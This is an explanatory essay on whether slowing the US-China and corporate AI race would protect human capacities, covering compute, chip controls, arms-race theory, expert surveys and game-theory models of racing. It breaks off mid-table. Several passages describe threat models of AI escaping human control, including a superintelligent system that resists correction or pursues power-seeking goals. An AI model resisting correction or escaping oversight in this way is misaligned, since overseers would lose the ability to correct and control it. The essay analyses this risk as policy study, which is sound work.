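# The AI arms race and whether slowing it would protect human capacities

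## The question and the argument behind it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems write text and software, answer questions, converse and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. Some critics fear a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping somebody build a weapon. Others worry about the people who use the systems every day. A student who has a chatbot write her essays may never learn to write one, and a doctor who leaves diagnosis to software may lose the skill. These critics often blame the race too, because it brings new systems faster than schools, employers and families can adapt to them.

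The proposed remedy is to slow AI development. The question is whether this would protect human capacities, meaning the abilities to reason, judge, create, care and decide for oneself that people acquire and keep through practice. Pope Leo XIV has written about the danger to these capacities in an encyclical, and in 2026 the heads of several AI companies spoke in favour of a slower pace, though mainly for safety. Concern for safety and concern for human capacities do not necessarily support the same policy.

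### How developers make a frontier model

The dispute centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can do many kinds of task, from summarising a contract to writing a program. Each is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units, and learns how to answer from examples rather than from rules that people write. An algorithm runs the model on the examples and, where the model errs, adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units.

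*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" that has broad information but isn't specialised for any particular task.

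Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Sometimes human raters decide which outputs are good; in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They also test for dangerous abilities. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out after testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

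Developers then build the model into a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. A company may use the product only internally or release it to the public. Some companies publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them and sell access over the internet. After release, developers study how people use the system and continue to update it.

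A measure to slow AI can act on any of these stages. A chip shortage slows pre-training the most, a compulsory testing period delays release, and a school's ban on chatbots does neither.

### Why computing power matters

Most proposals for slowing development target computing power, or compute. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers have found regular relationships, which they call scaling laws, between a model's abilities and its training compute. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, claims that more than a decade of evidence supports these laws. He has a stake in the claim as chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American developer, but the industry's spending suggests that his competitors believe it too.

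ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes each step up in capability as multiplying the compute required. If, for illustration, each step takes ten times the compute of the one before, two steps take a hundred times as much and three take a thousand. This explains why, according to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. On the same assumption, a developer that lost half its chips would fall back by only about a third of a step, because halving is small compared with a tenfold change. ChinaTalk therefore argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect.

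Chips are physical objects that few firms can make, so governments can restrict them more easily than ideas. The restrictions do have effects. After the United States tightened its chip controls in late 2026, the president of Tencent, a Chinese technology conglomerate, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow (Hindustan Times, *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*).

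Progress does not depend on training compute alone, however. Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Developers can also copy abilities cheaply through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it helps developers who are behind catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

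### The developers and states at the end of 2026

Three American companies lead the AI race. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* reports that all three released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released several versions of Gemini 4, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The independent ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also develop large models.

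*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a rotating cast of dozens of Chinese companies rather than a small group at the top. They include the conglomerates Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have plenty of other income, and smaller firms such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which do not. Hindustan Times reported that they had trailed the frontier by around six months for some time, and ChinaTalk put the gap at six to seven months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen it to nine.

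The American and Chinese governments take part in the contest partly by controlling the chip trade. Washington restricts exports of the most advanced chips. It allows Chinese firms to buy the H200, a less advanced American chip, but Beijing has in effect blocked imports of it to push those firms towards domestic products.

### The argument in five premises

Popular versions of the case for slowing down tend to run several claims together. Mohamed Chebaro, a journalist writing in Arab News in September 2026, moved within a single column from job losses to harmful content for children, and from there to superpower rivalry and human extinction. Taken apart, the argument that concerns human capacities has five premises:

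1. Developers and states are in a race.
2. The race makes development faster than most of them would choose.
3. AI, as it is now spreading, weakens capacities that people have reason to keep.
4. Slower development would protect those capacities.
5. Development can be slowed at a cost worth paying.

None of these follows from the others, and people do in fact accept some and reject the rest.

AI developers may compete hard and still move at about the speed they would have chosen without rivals. There are other reasons to want speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If most developers wanted rapid progress for reasons like that, ending the rivalry would change little, and anyone who wanted a slower pace would have to impose it on them.

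Amodei still wants to slow down, but his reasons have almost nothing to do with human capacities. He fears that AI systems will slip out of human control, that criminals will use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and that they will disrupt the economy. He therefore favours pacing, or limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping the work. The Texas congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and propose to ban superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Casar's stated reason, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, is also the loss of human control, so a voter could support the ban while believing that chatbots make students smarter.

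Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time, since the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now argues that a year or two would let developers learn to make powerful models behave as intended. Anyone who hopes to protect human capacities by slowing development also has to say how the time would be used. A delay would help the student who writes essays only if her school used it to change how it teaches, a regulator used it to write rules, or researchers used it to find out which kinds of use do harm. Amodei mentions time for public deliberation as a further benefit, but only in passing.

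Someone can believe that AI weakens human capacities and still think slower development is the wrong remedy. Chebaro reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has suggested reserving 40 percent of occupations for humans. Companies could then improve their models as fast as they liked, and the protection would come from limiting how AI is used. Chebaro finds the idea "bizarre" because, he argues, markets and competition do not work that way. His objection has some force, but it also applies to slowing development, because a laboratory that wants to stay ahead faces much the same kind of pressure as an employer that wants to cut costs.

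Finally, a person may accept all the claims about the race and human capacities and still think a slowdown impossible or not worth the sacrifice. Chebaro gives the usual reason, which is that a slowdown in one country gives another the chance to catch up. Much depends on what kind of slowdown is meant and who would carry it out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development both "infeasible and undesirable", yet he asks for legislation to limit its speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the companies are in an "outright race" for market share and investors' money, and that the status quo invites the worst outcomes, but he objects to the idea that the industry should regulate itself.

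Because the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each one add up. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all five together about a 33% chance. The premises are probably not independent (a fierce race, for instance, makes a slowdown harder to arrange), so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how someone can find every premise plausible and still hesitate over the conclusion.

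### Development and adoption

The third premise describes a harm that comes from the adoption of AI, but the fourth proposes a remedy that acts on its development. Development is the making of new and more capable models, while adoption is the uptake of existing models by people and organisations. If AI weakens human capacities, it does so through adoption, since a model that nobody uses cannot affect anyone's skills. Bengio and colleagues likewise class risks to human autonomy as "systemic", meaning that they result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy.

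If every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow, the number of people handing their work to existing ones could keep rising for a long time. By early 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and in some countries over half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably still below 10 percent. Wade (2026), in *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need*, observes that most companies are nowhere close to using all the capabilities already available. The columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts OpenAI's claim to have solved 377 open mathematical questions with his own bank, which still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. Even expert users do not always switch to the newest model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter on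 AI, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and added that he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

Still, the two processes are connected. New models can do things that old ones could not, so people can hand over more tasks to them. They also make existing abilities cheaper. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol roughly matched the earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as a model for everyday work. The two processes are also linked financially. According to the Mint column, heavy spending on training puts laboratories under pressure to show revenue, and this is why Anthropic launched Ode, a joint venture that places its engineers in companies outside the technology sector. Slower development might relieve that pressure, but laboratories that could no longer compete on new models might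 instead put their effort into selling the ones they had.

Public debate often blurs the distinction. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian complains that talk of an "AI race" with China confuses the capability of frontier models with other things, such as signs of AI's real-world impact. People then conclude that China is catching up, although evaluations over the past year have consistently placed its models behind American ones. Critics make the same mistake about human capacities when they point to students who rely on existing chatbots and conclude that nobody should train a larger model.

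Delayed release, in which a company finishes a model and then holds it back for months of safety tests, falls somewhere between the two. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. That is a serious defect for people who fear losing control of AI, since the company may already be using the model for its own work. It matters much less to people who worry about students and doctors, who cannot hand a new task to a model until they have access to it.

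## What an arms race is, and how far AI development is one

The first premise, that developers and states are in a race, looks like the easiest of the five to accept, but people use "race" for several kinds of competition, and the kind affects the remedy. The leading American companies released their latest flagship models within days of one another, and politicians in Washington routinely speak of a race with China. A government can pass a law to slow two companies that compete for customers, but no higher authority can do the same to two states that fear each other.

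### Build-up, reaction and relative position

Scholars of international relations developed the idea of an arms race by studying armed states. Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, described it in 1958 as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fear. Colin Gray, a strategist, added in 1971 that the parties see each other as adversaries and that each plans its forces around what the other has done and may do next. On this view, each side must be building up partly because the other is, and must care about its strength relative to the other.

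The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War meets all these conditions. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany began building ships of the same type. In 1909 the British government, alarmed by the pace of German construction, decided to build eight more battleships instead of four. Those eight would have added little to British security if Germany had then built eight more of its own.

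Reaction is the hardest of these conditions to prove. Two countries may both enlarge their armies because each fears a third, or because each has generals who want a large army, and this looks like an arms race from outside. The test is whether either country would have built less if the other had. The answer matters for slowing AI because a deal between rivals can remove only the speed that their rivalry causes.

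Other contests lack one or more of these features. In ordinary competition, such as between two bakeries in one town, both can do well and neither has to add ovens because the other did. In a commercial race, firms hurry because being early brings customers and investment, but the losers lose only money and the public may gain from the rush. A race for a single prize, such as a patent, ends when somebody wins and the runner-up gets nothing, whereas an arms race need not end. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) observes that victories in the nuclear arms race and the space race did not last long or mean much.

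### Military AI

Military AI is the most literal candidate for an arms race, since it involves weapons and declared adversaries. Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, said in a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that her colleagues had examined almost 3,000 AI tenders from the Chinese military. Besides the giant state-owned arms makers, they found smaller, newer companies and universities with no traditional links to defence.

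This is good evidence of a build-up, but it doesn't show that the Chinese military buys AI because the Pentagon does. Still, there are reasons to expect such a reaction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that automated warfare leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, so a state whose opponent automates has a motive to automate too. They also note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Planners therefore have to guess at a rival's strength and may well overestimate it.

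However, the military contest is only loosely tied to frontier models. The US government first justified its chip controls partly as a way to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. According to Toner, observers soon objected that drones carry small chips, very different from those in data centres. A limit on frontier training might therefore leave much of the military build-up unaffected.

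### The companies

The American AI companies match one another's moves more visibly than the two armies do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage arguing that the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is between companies, most of them based in the United States. AGI usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Relative position matters to these companies too, because customers and investors compare their models and can take their money elsewhere.

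But a company that falls behind loses sales, and possibly its independence, while a state that falls behind in an arms race may fear for its survival. The public also has much less at stake in which company wins. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, wrote in TIME in 2023 that for most people it may not matter whether Meta beats Microsoft, though researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a great deal. The companies are also subject to a government that could bind them all at once. Their competition is best described as a commercial race in which the rivals have picked up some habits of an arms race.

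Competition in AI would become more dangerous if the companies believed that the first to build a self-improving AI would win for good. A company that believed this would have a reason to take risks that no ordinary software firm would take for market share.

### Washington and Beijing

American officials have spoken openly of a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), judged that the idea had not yet significantly influenced military or industrial policy. They wrote that the dominant aim in American politics was still to keep a general technological advantage over China, which is itself a matter of relative position.

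In July 2025 the Trump administration released an action plan on "winning the race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the government was now treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump expressing the same idea: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Officials disagree about what winning means, though. Toner notes that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, defined it as a larger share of the chip market, so that every chip sold to China counts as a gain. The older view is that each sale gives away an advantage. States in an arms race do not usually sell each other the means to catch up, and Rendall and colleagues cite the sale of H200 chips as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The government tightened its chip controls in late 2026, which weakens their point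 somewhat.

Beijing's statements are harder to interpret, partly because the same Chinese term covers both AGI and the more mundane "general-purpose AI". In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its more recent "AI Plus" plan pairs AI with other sectors, such as manufacturing and health care. Some American commentators concluded that China cared about applications and had left AGI to the Americans, but Toner's colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang replied that it was pursuing both.

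*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment. But Toner sees little evidence that China's leaders are pursuing AGI the way leading American companies and China's DeepSeek are. She doubts that the American government is doing so either.

The evidence that the two countries are reacting to each other is strongest in chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls provoke a Chinese response and Washington then takes harsher measures. But Toner's account suggests that some of the Chinese build-up would have happened anyway. She says that by 2015 at the latest, Beijing assumed that the United States would try to cut it off and that China would have to make its own chips. American action against the Chinese firms ZTE and Huawei confirmed this belief. She therefore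 thinks that later controls on chip-making machinery changed Chinese behaviour rather little, and that the effect of controls on the chips themselves is more debatable.

The United States and China are also building somewhat different things. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) reports that private investment drives American AI, while state planning drives Chinese AI. The United States leads in large models and commercial software, and China leads in "physical AI", which puts AI into machines. In their naval arms race, by contrast, Britain and Germany both built dreadnoughts. The contest between the United States and China resembles an arms race in chips and perhaps in weapons, but there is little evidence that each government builds frontier models because the other does.

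### No finish line, and no safe victory

Toner accepts that the United States competes with China, but she objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line and nothing for whoever crosses it second. AI systems may instead keep improving and spread through many applications, with no point at which one country has won. CSET reports that she made the same objection earlier to Vox. She worries that if officials believe whoever is slightly ahead at the end wins everything, they will accept sacrifices that would look foolish in a long rivalry.

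Toner allows that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, might be an exception. If two developers are a month apart when the leader's systems begin to improve themselves, and each round makes the next one faster, that month could grow into a lead that nobody can close. She thinks it is not at all clear that this will happen. Even if it does, she expects that China could probably steal the winning model, though it might lack the computing power to use it fully.

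Her objection counts against calling AI development a race for a single prize, but much less against calling it an arms race. Britain and Germany had no finish line either when they spent years building up their navies to compete with each other. An "ongoing competition" of the kind she describes can still push both sides to go faster than they would like.

Grace questions whether AI development has the same payoffs as a classic arms race. In a classic race, she writes, both sides spend money on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a side that stops will lose. Either side could in theory get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, if it has goals that conflict with human ones and the ability to pursue them. In that case, even the side that builds it first could lose by rushing.

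She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everybody could reach them by stepping carefully. One person reasons that he would sprint more carefully than Bob, and that Bob might sprint, so he had better go first. If the ice breaks, they all fall in. Whether sprinting makes sense depends, according to Grace, on how much safety a slower pace buys, how far one party's precautions protect the rest, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. It also depends on how others respond, and people can talk, make commitments and check that others keep them. (Models of racing put such conditions into mathematical form, as the next section explains.)

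I find no answer to Grace in the observation that companies race anyway, because she is describing what would be wise for them.

But her argument gives people a reason to hold back only if they believe in the danger and think it at least as bad as defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

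### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is largely fictional, and dangerous. He concludes, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of it. If Americans act on the story, China may feel compelled to race, which would make the story true.

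Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to China's 2017 plan, which technology and defence circles in the United States noticed at once. According to the article, technology companies then began to use the race to fend off regulation. An early case was the 2018 Senate testimony of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. In August 2026 he was still stressing the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

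*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies invoke national security to keep domestic rules and international agreements weak. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare collected similar statements from the campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, including the line "we can’t let China get the upper hand" from one advertisement.

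A self-interested claim can still be true, and Rendall and colleagues accept that some who tell the story probably believe it. Senior officials in the Biden administration had no product to sell, yet journalists who spoke to them privately reported that the wish to keep China from getting ahead on AI motivated every move.

The usual reply to the critics is that belief in a race changes behaviour whether or not the belief is true. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued early on that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. This concedes much of what Ó hÉigeartaigh says, since he too thinks that the story of a race has effects. But it also means that showing the story to be false will not end the pressure to compete, because a government that doubts the race must still deal with a rival that believes in it.

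Belief in an AI race affects some government behaviour more than others. The US government talked of a race while it loosened its chip controls, so such talk is a poor guide to how hard a government is racing. The effect of that talk on regulation is easier to see and bears directly on human capacities. A moratorium on state AI laws could have blocked limits on how schools or employers use AI, even though such limits need not slow the training of any model.

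### Three risks of a race to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Their October 2026 paper sets out what could go wrong if both countries did race.

The United States could lose the race, since at most one side can win and no side is guaranteed to. The winner's lead might also be short-lived if spies could steal its methods.

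A race could also start a war. It would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, so two states might both go to war expecting to win. And a state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. The paper gives reasons to doubt this, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's data centres. But according to the paper, the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

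They think humans could also lose control of AI altogether, a risk they consider new and potentially far worse. Developers cannot yet be sure that a system that behaves well in training has the goals they intended, and a superintelligent system with other goals might resist correction. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Racing increases the risk because it takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and hinders cooperation.

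It also exposes everybody to the least cautious developer, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 41%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued in 2024 that America should race to build a lead so that it could then use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China doesn't attack while America pulls ahead, and if the US government cares about safety once it has the lead. They see little sign of that concern in the Trump administration. The second assumption seems weaker, since a government that has raced for years out of fear of its rival may never feel far enough ahead to stop.

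They also note that AI differs from battleships in that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### How experts rate the danger of competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic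 harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush out AI systems to gain an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if governments and organisations added no new safeguards, and at 7% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". With those efforts, the chance for dangerous capabilities fell by a similar amount, to 12%.

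These figures do not show whether a race exists, because the experts rated a description that already assumed one. They also do not show that slowing down would work. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would be effective, and they left the "pragmatic" efforts undefined, so each expert may have pictured different policies. The numbers may also be too high. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do.

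The same study includes a risk much closer to human capacities, "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers dependence on AI that compromises people's autonomy and weakens their social ties. It came eighth when the experts named the risks that most concerned them, but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have weighed concerns that the severity scale did not fully capture. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy, but not the loss of a skill.

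## Why rivals race when each would rather go slower

The second premise of the case for slowing down is that the race makes AI development faster than most of the racers would choose. The usual explanation is that each would slow down if the others did but is afraid to do it alone. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, disputes this reasoning, which it sums up as the belief that "if we don't build it, then they will" and that this would be worse.

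Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when this reasoning is sound. A game theory model lists each side's choices and uses numbers, called payoffs, to represent how much each side values every outcome. The numbers are usually invented, but their order alone often determines whether rivals race and what could stop them.

### Two games and their remedies

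Suppose two states, A and B, can each hold back or race. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

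Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would get 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. The remedy is to change the payoffs. If racing carried a penalty of 2, racing alone would bring 2 and racing together would bring −1, so each side would do better to hold back whatever the other did. Two states would have to impose such a penalty on each other.

The second table uses numbers from *The Manhattan Trap*, where Katzke and Futerman call this game a "trust dilemma". (In their printed table, the two cells in which one state races alone appear to be swapped. The order here is the one their argument needs.)

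| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this trust game, if B holds back, A gets 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing, so A races only if it expects B to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both sides prefer mutual restraint. Each side lacks assurance that the other will hold back, and verification is one way to provide it.

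A doesn't need complete assurance that B will hold back. Let p be the probability that B does. Holding back then gives A an average of 10p, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better once p exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this kind of reasoning that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone brought 9 and mutual racing 5, it would still be a trust game, but A would need to be more than 83% confident that B would hold back.

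### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early and influential model of how many precautions competitors in an AI race would take. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a precaution level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution level is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

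A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With that level of enmity and μ = 2, the model's formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
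| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

The result in the first row arises because a team's recklessness hurts it only if it wins. Otherwise, the winner's precautions decide the outcome. If the teams are evenly matched, each wins half the time when there are two and a fifth of the time when there are five. A small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount in either case. Each team therefore risks less by cutting precautions when there are five teams than when there are two, so it cuts them more.

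Knowing each other's abilities does harm because teams can then see when the race is close. If every team knows that the leader's ability is only 0.3 above the runner-up's, the leader at full enmity takes precautions of just 0.3. If it took more, the runner-up could overtake it by taking none. Precautions of 0.3 leave a 70% chance of disaster. A team that didn't know how close its rivals were would not have this reason to cut its precautions.

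Adding teams can also lower the risk. If skill matters far more than risk-taking (μ = 10) and teams know only their own ability, two teams run a 1.3% risk of disaster and five teams about 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. For five teams that don't know any team's ability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

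In the trust game, each rival needs to know whether the other is holding back. The result about information seems to count only against openness about a rival's ability. An inspector who could confirm that a rival was holding back without revealing its ability would give assurance without telling anyone how close the race was. In practice, it may be hard to confirm a rival's restraint without revealing its ability.

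Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out two possibilities that matter for a slowdown. Teams can choose how careful to be, but they cannot agree to stop. The model also does not allow for a disaster to be worse for a team than its bitterest enemy's success.

### A model in which states can pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, changed both of these features. In their model two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Five quantities determine what they do:

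- The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the rivals are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and if its rival wins safely it gets 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm that an uncontrolled superintelligence does to each state, measured against the value of a safe win. If C is 5, the catastrophe is as bad as five safe wins are good.
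- Uncertainty, σ, is how easily the weaker side can win by luck.
- The safety level, s, is the probability that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

There are four possible outcomes, called "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause because the danger outweighs any gain. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races.

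Suppose two rivals are equal, with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins safely half the time, for a payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer gains a head start of (1 − s)/σ = 1.5. The model converts this into odds of e^1.5 (where e is the constant 2.718, not enmity), or about 4.5 to 1, so the racer wins with a probability of 0.818.

If a state expects its rival to pause, it compares these payoffs:

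- pausing: 0.5
- racing: 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

They are equal when C is about 1.6. Above that, pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival. Against a racing rival, the comparison is different:

- pausing: 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C
- racing: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C

Now the payoffs are equal only when C reaches about 8.9. This threshold is so much higher because the rival, with its 15% risk, will probably win anyway, so pausing alone lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

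When C is below 1.6, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values they are in a trust game, where a state should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will. The minimum confidence required falls from 79% at C = 2 to 20% at C = 5. Persuading governments that the danger is serious therefore also makes an agreement between them less dependent on perfect checks.

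If σ is 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the head start shrinks to 0.75, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins only 68% of the time instead of 82%. The two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing becomes reasonable at a much lower C, and the range in which the states need to trust each other narrows sharply. The danger of racing is still 15%, but the thresholds fall because racing adds less to a state's chance of winning.

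Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all. Their formulas do not quite match that description, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them builds superintelligence even if both pause. "Pausing" in the model therefore means proceeding slowly enough to remove all the danger, which is more attractive than a moratorium that might last for decades or fail to make the technology safe.

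Subversion arises only when the rivals are unequal. With σ back at 0.1 and a gap Δ of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard keeps racing until C passes about 3.6, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. On these figures, the laggard is harder to persuade to pause. Nobody knows what value of Δ corresponds to the six months or so by which Chinese models trail American ones.

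### The assumed risk of 15 percent

Roussel and colleagues based the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, though no survey produced it directly. They note that between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale, and that an older survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These surveys concern advanced AI in general, whereas the 15% in the model represents the added risk of racing compared with a risk-free pause.

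The formulas give these thresholds for equal rivals when one quantity at a time changes:

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
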